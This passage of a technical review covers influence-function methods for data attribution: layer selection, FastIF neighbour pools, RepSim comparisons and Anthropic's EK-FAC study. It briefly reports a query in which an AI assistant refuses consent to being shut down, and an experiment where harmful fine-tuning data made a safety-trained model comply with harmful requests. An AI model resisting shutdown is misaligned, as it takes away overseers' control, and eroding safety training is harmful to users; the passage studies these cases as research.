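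Both methods ignore validation examples that the model got wrong. On Mistral, voting moved TracIn on the classification head from 12th place to joint first. Averaging their reported accuracies over the eight tasks shows how much the choice of layers still mattered:

| Layers used | TracIn, averaged | TracIn, voting | DataInf, averaged | DataInf, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 74.2 | 77.6 | not tested | not tested |
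| Layers 0–7 | 75.2 | 78.6 | 74.9 | 78.8 |
| Layers 8–15 | 73.3 | 78.2 | 75.7 | 78.3 |
| Layers 16–23 | 70.8 | 77.7 | 72.1 | 77.6 |
| Layers 24–31 | 70.2 | 77.7 | 69.7 | 77.5 |
| Classification head | 70.2 | 77.7 | 69.8 | 77.1 |
| All layers | 70.2 | 78.3 | 73.6 | 78.2 |

Random removal gave 73.6, and the ideal filter gave 81.9. The best choice of layers for TracIn was 5 points better than the worst with averaging, but about 1 point better with voting. The classification head evidently contained information about wrong labels that averaging had hidden.

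For the classification head, the votes came from different validation examples, so this improvement can't have come from combining attention layers. Leaving out the misclassified examples may also have helped. But voting generally made cosine scoring worse on Mistral, perhaps because cosine scores have no extreme values to suppress, and on several models it lowered accuracy on CoLA, a test of grammatical acceptability.

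The table also includes the full-network baseline that Yeh and colleagues lacked for BERT. Averaged TracIn over all layers was no better than the classification head alone, and over 3 points worse than random removal. On Llama, too, the all-layer and head-only results were almost identical, at about 69%, 7 points below random removal. The head's scores are probably so large that they dominate the sum. DataInf over all layers did better, matching random removal on Mistral and reaching a win rate of 0.66 on RoBERTa-Large, close to the 0.70 of the best single group.

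For this task, the score from a well-chosen group of layers was often better than the full score, so the two must have ranked the training examples differently. Vitel and Chhabra also found only weak correlations between scores from early, middle and late layers, so a score from one part of the network is a poor substitute for a score from another.

### How far the two papers conflict

Yeh and colleagues looked for the examples behind a single prediction, while Vitel and Chhabra looked for examples that harm the model in general. In the toxicity tests, Yeh and colleagues removed at most 100 of 50,000 examples. Vitel and Chhabra removed 1,350 of 4,500, many with labels they had flipped themselves. An example can harm one prediction and help most others, so a layer good at finding one kind of example may not be good at finding the other.

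Vitel and Chhabra also trained their models differently, freezing the word embeddings and updating only the adapters and classification head. Their embedding scores therefore came from parameters that training didn't change, as in the frozen version of the no-overlap test. Their experiments can't show how well embedding scores would work if the embeddings were trained.

The results mostly agree where the experiments are most alike. With TracIn on RoBERTa-Large, the combination closest to the earlier study, Vitel and Chhabra also found the embeddings best and the classification head worst. Other layers did better than the embeddings mainly on larger models or with other scores. Even on Mistral, the ten-position variant had a win rate of 0.58 with TracIn, slightly below the 0.61 of the first attention layers.

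The success of voting on the last layer doesn't contradict the removal tests. With one query and one layer, voting leaves the order of the training examples unchanged, so it can't help explain a single prediction. Its success over many queries may support part of the earlier diagnosis. If the same badly fitted training examples get extreme scores for almost every query, as Yeh and colleagues observed, they will dominate an average over 500 queries, whereas voting limits how much each query can contribute.

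The two papers disagree about why the last layer gives poor results, and the evidence is against the cancellation ratio as the cause. They also disagree about how widely the advice to use embeddings applies. Vitel and Chhabra tested this further by fine-tuning Qwen and Mistral on three generative datasets, two of arithmetic problems and one of sentence transformations. They checked whether training examples from the same category as a query ranked above the others.

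Early layers did consistently worse than later ones, which supports the conclusion that the first layers aren't generally best. The last few attention layers usually did worse than those just before them. The best results were generally around layers 20 to 24, although this varied with the model, dataset and method. But on the classification tasks, Mistral's best layers had been in the first half of the network, so the best layers differed between kinds of task.

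### Influence and plain similarity in language models

Choosing better layers matters less if influence scores don't suit the task. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested DataInf, plain gradient dot products and the older Hessian-based method LiSSA on Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B, and compared them with RepSim, which ranks training examples by how similar their internal representations are to the query's. They fine-tuned the models with LoRA and computed influence using all the adapters, so the influence methods' poor results can't be due to leaving out trained layers.

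One experiment used a safety-trained chat model fine-tuned on a mixture of harmful and harmless instructions. Given a harmful response as the query, each method had to find the harmful training examples. When these made up 8% of the data, the top-ranked example for Llama was harmful 97.7% of the time with RepSim, 7.3% with DataInf, and less than 1% with the other two influence methods.

There is good evidence that the harmful examples made the model comply with harmful requests. Fine-tuning on harmless examples alone left the success rate of harmful requests at 0.48%, while the mixed data raised it to 90.48%. Sindlinger and colleagues criticise earlier influence studies of pretraining data for not checking whether the top-ranked examples had the property that caused the model's behaviour. Here the expected property is clearly harmfulness, and ranking by influence failed to identify the examples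 that had it.

The gap between RepSim and the influence methods varied a lot between tasks. On arithmetic problems in ten categories, every influence method ranked an example of the right category first at least 94% of the time, and RepSim always did. On a dataset of sentences expressing five emotions, the influence methods scored between 27% and 33% on Llama, compared with 88.5% for RepSim. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned new models on the selected examples, RepSim's selections also gave better accuracy on the emotion and grammar tasks.

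One of three explanations Li and colleagues offer is that damping makes the inverse Hessian almost the same in every direction, which would turn a Hessian-based score into a plain dot product. They argue that this happens when the Hessian has few directions of nonzero curvature. But with damping of 0.1, the inverse is 10 in a flat direction and 0.9 in a direction with curvature 1. If the curvature estimate comes from the training gradients, as in DataInf, those gradients have no component in the flat directions, so those directions don't affect the score. The argument is therefore incomplete, although LiSSA and the plain dot product gave nearly identical results in most of the tests.

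Another explanation is that fine-tuning may not have converged. Influence scores were unstable from one checkpoint to the next, while RepSim was consistently accurate. The last explanation is that changes in parameters may not reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful data and on harmless data moved Llama's parameters equally far, by 0.13, but only the harmful data made it unsafe. This is weak evidence against influence functions, because they multiply the parameter change by the query's gradient and so account for the direction of the change. The two fine-tuned models were 0.18 apart, so their parameters had moved in different directions.

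Vitel and Chhabra suggest that the poor results may come from the default practice of averaging over all layers, and argue that better layers and voting could improve them. Their own results for all-layer TracIn make this plausible, but they didn't repeat the harmful-data experiment. Similarity isn't always enough either, despite RepSim's success. In Yu and colleagues' experiments with invented facts, ranking documents by final-layer similarity did poorly. Harmful instructions differ from harmless ones in subject and tone, which representations capture well, whereas decoys worded like the query differ only in the fact they state.

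### Middle layers or the output layer

Later work has not settled on a single layer. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, which chose training data for several benchmarks, supports using the middle layers. Its method rewords each benchmark question in several ways and looks for a layer whose gradients are large but change little between versions. It chose layers 12 to 16 of 32 in LLaMA-2-7B and layers 18 to 23 of 36 in Qwen3-4B.

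*Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* compared the training sets selected with five different wordings of the same questions. On LLaMA-2, the sets overlapped by an average of 56% when selected using gradients from the chosen layer and 49% when selected using TracIn. Models trained on the data selected using the chosen layer also did slightly better than those trained on data selected using TracIn or LESS, a similar method that compares gradients at several checkpoints. Averaging scores from the best three or five layers added only about 0.2 points. Even the complete method, which also uses text similarity, beat random selection by only 2.1 points on LLaMA-2 and 1.0 on Qwen3.

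Ran, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution*, instead use only the output layer of generative models. They measured each layer's share of the squared gradient length and found that it peaked sharply at the output layer. In the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo, an open language model, the output layer's share was almost 28 times an average internal layer's. They acknowledge that large gradients don't guarantee a useful ranking. Vitel and Chhabra also found with TracIn that summing over layers can do worse than random when the last layer dominates the sum.

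A better reason to expect the output layer to work in a generative model is that its gradient also shows which tokens the model got wrong, because a language model has a separate error for each of tens of thousands of tokens. A classifier with two classes has only one independent prediction error, so its last-layer gradient contains little more than the size and direction of that error and the representation of the input. Lam and colleagues saw the effect of this in translation, where output-layer scores were high whenever the English sentences matched.

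This makes the score sensitive to exact wording, so Ran and colleagues add a second score. It replaces the list of token errors with the difference between the model's expected embedding and the correct token's embedding. Similar words have similar embeddings, so errors on synonyms count as related. For the query "The cat is sleeping on the blanket", the original score ranked "Feline dozing on coverlet" sixth of seven candidates, below an advertisement for cat food and blankets. The second score ranked it fourth, above the advertisement.

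The output-layer gradient is also much easier to compute, because both its factors are available once the model has processed the text, without tracing errors back through the network. Keeping only the errors for 128 likely tokens and the correct one preserved 99.6% of the errors' squared size. Ran and colleagues could therefore score training data for a 32-billion-parameter model, where the gradient-based methods they compared needed too much memory.

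## FastIF: scoring only the nearest neighbours of a query

Leaving out layers makes each training example quicker to score, but finding the most influential examples still requires scoring them all. FastIF scores only the training examples most similar to the query. Guo and colleagues report a speedup of about 80 times and correlations above 95% with full influence. But with the number of neighbours that gave this speedup, the search found at most about a fifth of the most influential examples.

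### The procedure

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on about 390,000 sentence pairs from MultiNLI (MNLI), each labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They froze most of the layers and computed influence on all of the roughly 14.7 million parameters they trained, so any difference from full influence comes from the pool or from the estimate of the inverse Hessian.

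For each query, FastIF works in three steps:

1. Take the query's final-layer representation and find the k training examples whose representations are closest to it in Euclidean distance. A specialised search library called FAISS makes this very fast.
2. Estimate H⁻¹q, the inverse Hessian times the query's gradient.
3. Compute the gradient of each example in the pool, take its dot product with H⁻¹q, and rank the pool by the result.

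The second step uses LiSSA, which starts with q as its estimate and repeatedly applies

new estimate = q + (I − H) × old estimate

where I is the identity matrix. If the estimate settles at some x, then x = q + x − Hx, so Hx = q and x is H⁻¹q. With one parameter, H = 0.5 and q = 1, the estimates are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching the correct answer of 2. In a real network, each update estimates H from a small random batch of training examples.

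People usually run LiSSA once, with the largest batch that fits in memory. FastIF instead uses a single training example per update and averages several independent runs to reduce the extra noise. The runs can go on separate GPUs, which exchange results only once, to compute the average, and then divide the pool between them. Guo and colleagues tested settings on eight queries and measured the error of each as its distance from the setting that used the most compute. This shows how much accuracy the faster settings lose relative to that setting, but not how close any of them came to the exact H⁻¹q.

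### Where the speedup comes from

The average times per query, over ten queries, were:

| Training examples scored | Original Hessian step, 1 GPU | Faster Hessian step, 1 GPU | Faster Hessian step, 4 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 390,000 | over 2 hours | not reported | not reported |
| 10,000 nearest | 14.7 minutes | 6.6 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| 1,000 nearest | 10.9 minutes | 3.1 minutes | 1.5 minutes |

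Part of the 82-fold speedup from the first cell to the last comes from using four GPUs instead of one. On a single GPU, the speedup is 38-fold.

Most of the time saved comes from scoring only the pool of nearest neighbours. On one GPU, scoring 9,000 more examples adds about 3.5 minutes, or roughly 0.025 seconds per example. At that rate, scoring the whole training set would take about two and a half hours, while the faster Hessian step saves only about 8 minutes.

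These times also suggest that a much larger pool would still be fast to score. On four GPUs, each additional 1,000 examples adds about 0.1 minutes, so a pool of 50,000 should take a little over 6 minutes, which is about 19 times faster than the two-hour baseline.

### How many influential examples the pool contains

To measure recall, Guo and colleagues computed the influence of every training example for each of 100 queries, half of which the model had classified correctly. They then checked how many of the 10, 100 and 1,000 most influential examples were among the query's nearest neighbours.

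For the examples with the largest influence in either direction, recall was close to 60% with 50,000 neighbours and about 20% with 5,000. FastIF reports recall of about 15% and 1.5% for random pools of the same sizes, though these pools make up nearer 13% and 1.3% of the training set. The search is therefore much better than chance, but it missed about 40% of the most influential examples even with 50,000 neighbours.

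The fastest version of FastIF uses 1,000 neighbours. Guo and colleagues show its recall only on a graph, but it can't be higher than the recall of about 20% for 5,000 neighbours, because the 5,000 nearest include the 1,000 nearest. (Their list of tested pool sizes doesn't include 5,000, so the 20% may be a reading between two tested sizes.) The 82-fold speedup therefore comes with a recall of at most about 20%, while a recall of 60% would take about four times as long.

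Recall also differed between helpful and harmful examples. The pools contained more of the most harmful examples than of the most helpful ones when the model had classified the query correctly, and fewer when it had classified the query wrongly.

Guo and colleagues suggest that a misclassified query tends to have a few very helpful training examples and many moderately harmful ones. In a separate analysis of 100 misclassified MultiNLI queries, only 27% of the scored examples were helpful, but their influence was on average about three times as strong as that of the harmful ones. The analysis scored only each query's 1,000 nearest neighbours, so the remaining training examples may follow a different pattern.

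The last-layer formula suggests a fuller explanation. Strong influence requires a large error, and an example that the model misclassifies usually has a representation close to those of the class the model mistook it for. Suppose the model correctly classifies a query as a contradiction:

- The most helpful training examples are contradictions that the model mistakes for something else, so they are far from the query.
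- The most harmful ones have a different label but look like contradictions to the model, so they are close to the query.

If the model instead misclassifies the query, the query's representation is among those of the wrong class. Other contradictions that the model misclassifies in the same way are nearby, and these are the helpful examples.

An example in *RelatIF* (2020) fits this explanation. The query was the Russian name Vasyukov, given to a network trained to guess the language of a surname. The training examples with the highest ordinary influence included Tokovoi, Nasikan and Bakai, all Russian names that the network classified as Japanese. A pool of names similar to Vasyukov would probably not contain them. The paper's alternative score, which limits the influence of examples that affect the model's predictions generally, instead returned names such as Gasyukov and Tsayukov. Someone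 looking for a persuasive explanation might prefer that list, but it differs from the one that full influence gives.

### Why the correlations are high anyway

Guo and colleagues also compared FastIF's scores with full influence on 20 queries. With 1,000 neighbours, the Pearson correlation was 99.8% and the Spearman correlation 99.5%. With 10,000, the correlations were 99.9% and 99.7%.

These correlations must cover only the training examples in the pool, though the paper doesn't specify this. No other example has a FastIF score, and counting the missing scores as zero would leave about 389,000 examples tied. The Spearman correlation could then not exceed about 0.09, even if the pool contained exactly the 1,000 examples with the most extreme scores.

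For an example in the pool, FastIF and full influence use the same training gradient and differ only in their estimates of H⁻¹q. The correlations therefore show that the faster Hessian step works well. They don't measure what the similarity search missed, and a pool of 1,000 random examples would probably have given equally high correlations.

The same limit applies to any comparison within a fixed set of candidates. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) tests compressed influence scores for the language model OLMo 2 on 1,000 candidate texts and 100 queries. It measures their Spearman correlation with the uncompressed scores and how well they recover the top 20. This tests compression fairly, because both methods score the same texts. But the 1,000 candidates may include few of the top 20 texts in the whole training set, so a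 good result would not show that the method finds those.

### Removing the top examples and retraining

The removal test did include the effect of restricting scoring to a pool of neighbours. For ten queries, five of which the model had classified correctly, Guo and colleagues removed between 1 and 100 training examples and retrained the model. They removed either random examples or those ranked most helpful or most harmful by FastIF with 1,000 neighbours, FastIF with 10,000 neighbours or full influence.

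Removing helpful examples generally raised the loss on the query, and removing harmful ones lowered it. FastIF and full influence had similar effects, and both usually did better than random selection. Mucsányi and colleagues interpret the results as showing that a pool can be beneficial.

If FastIF missed at least four-fifths of the most influential examples, it's surprising that its choices worked as well as those of full influence. One possible reason is that influential examples are interchangeable, so low recall hardly matters. Suppose 500 training examples have almost the same influence on a query. A pool with a fifth of them still contains 100, and removing those should change the loss about as much as removing any other 100 of the 500.

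Guo and colleagues used only queries that had at least 100 helpful or harmful examples. This excludes queries whose predictions depend on a few training examples, where low recall would do the most damage. Ten queries are also too few to rule out a moderate difference between the methods.

Full influence might also overrate distant examples. In the retraining experiments on CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found that training images with a large effect on a test image usually looked like it, although they considered only pairs from the same class. Removing many similar examples at once may have an unusually large effect, because it leaves fewer substitutes. If so, nearest neighbours could be a good choice for a removal test even though they match the full influence ranking poorly.

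Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, compared the two kinds of example more directly. They trained image networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, removed between 1 and 20 training images for each test image, either its nearest neighbours or the images with the highest influence, and retrained. On CIFAR-10, removing either kind changed the predicted class for 19% to 23% of test images.

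This may not show that the two are interchangeable, because the changes may have had little to do with the removed images. Removing a single neighbour changed 21.2% of the predictions, while removing 20 changed only 19.5%. The loss also fell for about 70% of the test images after their nearest neighbours were removed, although removing helpful examples should raise it. Retraining from scratch probably caused most of these changes, but Yadav and Chaudhuri did not measure the effect of removing random images for comparison.

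They also froze all layers except the last when computing influence scores, and looked for influential images among only 1,000 drawn from the training set. A random sample of that size contains, on average, about 2% of the most influential CIFAR-10 images. Yadav and Chaudhuri suggest that this sampling may explain why the two methods gave such similar results.

### Tasks that need only a few good examples

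Guo and colleagues also used FastIF to improve a model's predictions. They evaluated the MultiNLI model on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose models that rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that one sentence follows from another because they share words. They repeated these steps ten times:

1. Pick ten validation examples at random from HANS.
2. Find the training examples that are most helpful for them.
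3. Fine-tune the model for one step on ten of these training examples.

Average accuracy on HANS rose by more than 5.8%, about 2.5% more than it did with fine-tuning directly on the validation examples. Fine-tuning on random examples helped less, and fine-tuning on harmful examples made the model worse. On the pairs that test the word-overlap shortcut, the loss improved but the accuracy did not.

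The method can also select training data that the model has not seen before. When the helpful examples came from the training part of HANS, accuracy rose by more than 5.9%. On ANLI, another difficult set of sentence pairs, it rose by more than 2.7%. On Amazon reviews, neither the helpful examples nor the validation examples made much difference. Guo and colleagues suspect that those validation examples were not representative of the test data.

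In another experiment, FastIF trained a second model to imitate the first model's predictions, then fine-tuned it on one influential example at a time. Helpful examples generally improved the imitation more than random ones for queries that the first model had classified correctly, and harmful examples did so for queries that it had misclassified.

All these uses need only a few examples with strong effects, so low recall does little harm as long as the pool contains some. The pool also doesn't need to reproduce the full ranking.

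### The objection about bias and wrong labels

Schioppa and colleagues also object that scoring only part of the training set may bias the results and can't identify difficult examples that a model has to memorise.

Choosing the pool from the query's nearest neighbours causes the bias. Every example in the resulting list will resemble the query, so the list isn't evidence that models learn mainly from similar examples.

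This problem affects one of FastIF's own findings, that training examples with influence on one kind of query usually have similar influence on other kinds. The correlation was 0.92 between influence on HANS pairs that test word overlap and influence on ordinary MultiNLI pairs. But FastIF scored only each query's 1,000 nearest neighbours, so only 5,380 of the 29,581 training examples scored for the word-overlap queries also had a score for the MultiNLI queries. The correlation therefore covers only training examples that were close to queries of both kinds, which might be expected to affect them in similar ways, and the other 24,201 could behave quite differently.

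FastIF is hard to use for finding mislabelled data, partly because scoring only a pool of neighbours doesn't speed up a search by self-influence. In that search, every example is its own query and needs only one score, so reducing the number of scores per query from 390,000 to 1,000 doesn't help. The slow part is computing H⁻¹r separately for each example, which takes FastIF two to three minutes on one GPU and would take about two years for the whole training set. The Arnoldi method avoids this problem because it runs its curvature calculation only once.

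A pool can still be useful if the search starts from a particular mistake. If a wrong label caused the mistake, the mislabelled example may well be similar to the query, and a suitable search can find it, as Lam and colleagues' word search did for their planted mistranslations. But the mislabelled example is a harmful one, and Guo and colleagues found that when a prediction was wrong, their pools had lower recall for harmful examples than for helpful ones.

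Schioppa and colleagues note that scoring only a pool of training examples can be combined with their faster Hessian calculation to save even more time. This is reasonable for explaining individual predictions, but leaving examples out saves less time as each score becomes faster to compute.

### Recent systems that search first

Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, tested the same idea on generative language models, using keyword search instead of nearest neighbours. They ranked 100,000 training documents with BM25, a standard keyword search formula similar to TF-IDF. They also computed influence for all of them with EK-FAC, a Hessian approximation that treats each layer separately. This took about an hour on 16 GPUs for each of 100 queries.

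For the model OLMo2-1B, the two top-100 lists had only 11% of their documents in common. Larger BM25 pools contained more of the 100 most influential documents, and their recall was not far from FastIF's for comparable shares of the data:

| Search method and training data | Pool's share of the data | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, 100,000 documents | 1% | 28% |
| Nearest neighbours, MultiNLI | 1.3% | about 20% |
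| Nearest neighbours, MultiNLI | 13% | close to 60% |
| BM25, 100,000 documents | 20% | about 65% |

Both studies ranked training data by the absolute value of its influence, but they used different models, tasks and estimates of H, so the resemblance may be a coincidence. Neither shows what to expect when the pool is a much smaller share of the data, such as 1,000 documents out of a billion (0.0001%).

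Anders and colleagues recommend searching with BM25 and then ranking the results by influence. About 80% of BM25's top 100 documents were among the 20,000 most influential, compared with 65% in the opposite direction. Influence scores also distinguished BM25's top 100 from random documents with an AUC of 0.83.

But those figures show only that the documents BM25 finds usually have higher influence scores than random ones. The opposite comparison, which indicates what the pool misses, used BM25 scores to distinguish the 100 most influential documents from random ones. The AUC was only 0.63, and Anders and colleagues acknowledge that BM25 may miss a considerable share of the most influential documents.

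The second step can still remove irrelevant results. For a query about opening locked doors, a document about Scrum, a project management method, ranked third by BM25 but 9,772nd by influence. The two rankings agreed almost completely for some queries and not at all for others, so how much the pool misses also depends on the query.

The overlap between the top-100 lists also depends on the influence method. It fell from 11% to 1% when Anders and colleagues used plain gradient dot products instead of EK-FAC. If EK-FAC is more accurate, some of a pool's apparent misses may come from errors in the influence scores. However, agreement with a keyword search doesn't by itself show that a method is accurate.

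Some systems leave out the second step. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes Steerling, a model whose developers trained a small network to convert the model's internal representation of an output into a search query. The system returns the training passages with the most similar representations. The paper calls this a scalable proxy for influence and does not present it as a causal account of the output.

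Another solution is to improve the search itself. *Influcoder* trains a small text encoder to give similar encodings to texts with high gradient influence on each other. In one test, the encoder searched 5,473 candidates for the training texts that state a particular fact. Its top 50 results contained 28% of those texts before this training and 46% afterwards, compared with 50% for LESS, which uses the model's gradients directly. In a separate test of how well different methods reproduced an influence ranking, similarity between the model's internal representations did worse than every gradient-based method.

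Once trained, the encoder scored examples 35 times faster than using gradients from the 4-billion-parameter target model. It was much less accurate on kinds of data it had not seen in training, and the influence it approximates leaves out the Hessian. The paper leaves combining the encoder with a fast search index to future work.

Garima and colleagues had already suggested computing every training example's gradients at the saved checkpoints in advance, compressing them by random projection if necessary, and putting them in a nearest-neighbour index. Searching this index for the largest dot products with the query's gradients ranks examples by TracIn directly, so an example with a large error isn't missed just because its representation is far from the query's.

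FastIF could use the same index. Influence is the dot product of H⁻¹q and r, and FastIF already computes H⁻¹q for each query, so searching the stored training gradients with H⁻¹q would rank the whole training set by influence. Computing the gradients would take about two and a half hours on one GPU, roughly as long as computing full influence for a single query, and every later query could reuse them. They would take up about 23 terabytes uncompressed, but only 1.6 gigabytes if each were compressed to 1,000 numbers.

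## Anthropic's 2023 study: MLP weights only and a keyword-filtered pool

FastIF explained the predictions of a classifier with 110 million parameters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, by Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic and the University of Toronto, computed influence for language models with up to 52 billion. At that size, using all the parameters or all the training data would have taken too much computation, so they began by computing influence on the MLP weights only and scoring only training text that shared words with the query. They used only the MLP weights throughout but dropped the word filter for most of their analysis.

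Anthropic's 2023 study used four pretrained models, the smallest with 810 million parameters, and divided the training text into 512-token sequences. Each query was a prompt and its completion, such as "Inflation is often measured using" followed by "the Consumer Price Index". In another, the shutdown query, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down.

### Attention and MLP layers

A transformer language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) part then processes each list separately, multiplying it by a weight matrix, applying a simple nonlinear function and multiplying the result by a second matrix. In "The capital of France is", attention can bring information about France to the last word, and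 the MLP can turn it into a prediction of "Paris".

In the usual transformer design, where each token is represented by a list of d numbers, a layer's attention has four d × d matrices and its MLP has two d × 4d matrices. The MLP therefore holds two thirds of the layer's weights.

### How EK-FAC approximates the Hessian

Grosse and colleagues use the Gauss-Newton Hessian and ignore interactions between layers, which leaves a separate curvature block for each weight matrix. Even one block is too large to store. A matrix with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its block has 16 trillion entries.

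An older method, K-FAC, compresses the block by exploiting the form of the gradient, which for one token is the product of the matrix's input and the error signal at its output. K-FAC assumes that the sizes of the two are unrelated, so it needs only a 1,000 × 1,000 table of how the inputs vary together and a similar 4,000 × 4,000 table for the error signals.

That assumption can be wrong. In a layer with a single weight, for example, half the tokens might have an input of 2 and an error signal of 1, and the other half an input of 1 and an error signal of 2. The gradient is always 2, so the average squared gradient, which gives the curvature, is 4. K-FAC multiplies the average squared input (2.5) by the average squared error signal (2.5) and gets 6.25 instead.

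EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, keeps K-FAC's directions but measures the curvature along each one:

1. Run the model on training text, drawing the "correct" next tokens at random from the model's own predictions. Build the two tables for each weight matrix.
2. Compute the eigenvectors of both tables. Each pair, one from each table, defines a direction in the space of that matrix's weights, which makes 4 million directions in the example.
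3. Run more text and average the squared gradient along each direction. This average is the curvature λ.
4. For each query, divide the gradient's component along each direction by λ plus damping. The dot product of the result with a training gradient is the influence score.

In the one-weight example, step 3 gives the correct value of 4. Step 3 also helps with long texts, because a sequence's gradient is a sum over tokens that may be related. Grosse and colleagues build the tables as if tokens were independent, but use the true summed gradients in step 3.

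Unlike the Arnoldi method, EK-FAC keeps every direction within a layer, including those with little curvature. For the matrix above, it stores 21 million numbers, about five times as many as the matrix contains. To save memory on the largest model, the researchers split each table into two blocks and ignored the connections between them. On the 810-million-parameter model, splitting the tables only slightly lowered the scores' correlation with ordinary EK-FAC scores.

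*Better Hessians Matter* (2025) separates the approximations in this method and points out that two of them overlap in networks with piecewise-linear activation functions. In these networks, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton version removes only some interactions between layers, which EK-FAC would discard anyway.

To check accuracy, Grosse and colleagues compared EK-FAC with the PBRF, a local alternative to retraining that influence functions approximate better than they approximate retraining itself. EK-FAC agreed with the PBRF about as well as the much slower LiSSA did, and better than plain gradient dot products, both on small networks and on the 810-million-parameter model. In a search of 100,000 sequences for the inflation query, 36 of EK-FAC's top 50 contained "inflation", "measure" or "consumer price index", compared with 10 of the top 50 by dot product. The eigenvalue correction,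 which takes an extra pass over the training data, may matter less than these results suggest. Sindlinger and colleagues left it out because it didn't clearly improve their results.

### Why only the MLP weights

For simplicity, Grosse and colleagues treated all parameters outside the MLPs, including attention weights and embeddings, as fixed. They thought this was acceptable because the MLPs contain most of a transformer's parameters and earlier research had located factual knowledge there. They admit that the restriction "probably misses some patterns of influence" that pass through the other parameters.

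Training had changed those parameters, so leaving them out drops their terms from the full score. The number of weights doesn't determine how large those terms are. The argument about factual knowledge is reasonable for the inflation query but weaker for translation or role-play, which the study also covers. In the translation experiments by Körner and colleagues, for example, the parameters that most encouraged copying were attention parameters.

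The comparison with the PBRF doesn't settle the matter either, since the paper doesn't specify whether the attention weights could change in that test.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, provide better evidence that influence on the MLP weights predicts the effect of retraining. They used the same restriction to study two Cohere models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. To justify the method, they fine-tuned models on three smaller datasets, removed the most helpful training examples by EK-FAC, by gradient dot product or at random, and fine-tuned again five times:

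| Test | Random | Dot product | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, 300 examples removed (perplexity) | 22.15 | 22.45 | 23.05 |
| 7B model on reading comprehension, 2,000 of 8,000 removed (accuracy) | 57% | 43% | 38% |
| 7B model on multiple-choice questions, 2,500 of 10,000 removed (accuracy) | 81% | 79% | 74% |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so removing helpful examples should raise it. The examples EK-FAC chose had the largest effect in all three tests, although its lead over the dot product in the two accuracy tests was only 5 points, about as large as the variation between runs. Influence on the MLP weights can therefore identify examples that matter in fine-tuning. Ruis and colleagues didn't repeat the tests with attention included, so we don't know how much better the full score would have done. They also didn't retrain on pretraining data,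 which would have taken far too much compute.

### Later work on attention weights

Researchers who extended EK-FAC to fine-tuned models in 2025 found that MLP parameters contributed proportionally more to influence estimates than attention parameters, and suggested using the MLPs alone for large models as a practical compromise. That supports using only MLP weights, but the smaller contribution from attention can still change which examples rank first. If two training sequences score 1.0 and 0.9 on the MLP weights and 0.1 and 0.3 on the attention weights, the second has the higher total, 1.2 against 1.1.

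Vitel and Chhabra's good results from attention layers don't contradict this, because all their trainable adapters were on attention layers, so they had no MLP scores to compare.

EK-FAC also works on attention weights. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses it to trace which training data shaped particular attention heads, the units that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. One kind, the induction head, helps a model continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. A head compares tokens by multiplying the outputs of its query and key matrices. To account for how these matrices interact, the method approximates their curvature as one block instead of treating them as separate layers.

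Even with attention included, influence may reveal little about how such heads first form. Grosse and colleagues note that the Gauss-Newton Hessian treats the model's outputs as linear in its parameters, so it can't represent learning that requires several matrices to change together, as with induction heads.

The MLP restriction is still in use. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), which studies how to change a model's behaviour by editing influential training examples, computes EK-FAC influence only on selected MLP layers.

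### A pool chosen by shared words

EK-FAC makes H⁻¹q fast to compute, but each training sequence still needs a gradient. Computing gradients for the whole pretraining corpus would cost as much as pretraining, which Grosse and colleagues put at millions of dollars, and a simple search would have to repeat this for every query. They therefore first tried a pool, as FastIF does, but chose it by shared words instead of similar representations. For each query, they scored only the 10,000 sequences with the highest TF-IDF score:

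score = Σ IDF(t) × (k₁ + 1) × present(t) / (k₁ + present(t)), summed over the query's tokens t

IDF(t) = log[(C − n(t) + 0.5) / (n(t) + 0.5) + 1]

Here present(t) is 1 if the training sequence contains the token and 0 if it doesn't, C is the number of sequences in the corpus, n(t) is the number that contain the token, and k₁ is 1.5. (The paper describes the sum as running over the training sequence's tokens, but then the score wouldn't depend on the query.)

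The fraction in the formula is 2.5/2.5 = 1 when the token is present and 0 when it is absent, so the constant k₁ has no effect and the score is the total IDF of the query's tokens that appear in the sequence. In a corpus of a million sequences, a token that appears in 100 of them adds 9.2 to the score, while one that appears in half of them adds 0.7.

This pool was an efficient way to find highly influential sequences. Grosse and colleagues estimated that for most queries they would have to score about 5 million unfiltered sequences, or 500 times the size of the pool, to find ten at least as influential as the pool's top ten. They based the estimate on a power law fitted to the highest influence scores, but a statistical test rejected the power law for two of eight queries.

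Anthropic's researchers nevertheless concluded that filtering "significantly biases the results", for two reasons. First, when two queries have different influential sequences, it is unclear whether the model learned the two behaviours from different data or the keyword search just returned different pools. FastIF's comparison between kinds of query had the same problem. Second, the pool leaves out text that expresses a related idea in different words, which hides some of the most interesting influence.

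The second objection becomes more serious as models grow. For the shutdown query on the 810-million-parameter model, all of the top 20 sequences shared short phrases with the query, such as "continue existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequences shared few words with the query. One was a scene from a science-fiction novel in which a computer called Hal asks why the crew can't stay. Another, which a keyword search could easily miss, described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert.

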